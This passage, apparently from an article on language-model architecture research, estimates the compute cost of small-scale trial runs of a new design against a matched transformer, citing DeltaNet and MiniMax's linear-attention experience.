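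Such a group could begin with a model smaller than 8 billion parameters. The researchers who revived DeltaNet trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version on 100 billion tokens, which would cost about $1,100 in processor time at the rates used here. Five runs of a new design and five of a matched transformer would cost around $11,000. These runs could reveal a large loss of capability before the group spent money on a bigger release, but they couldn't show how the design performs at full size, as MiniMax discovered with linear attention.
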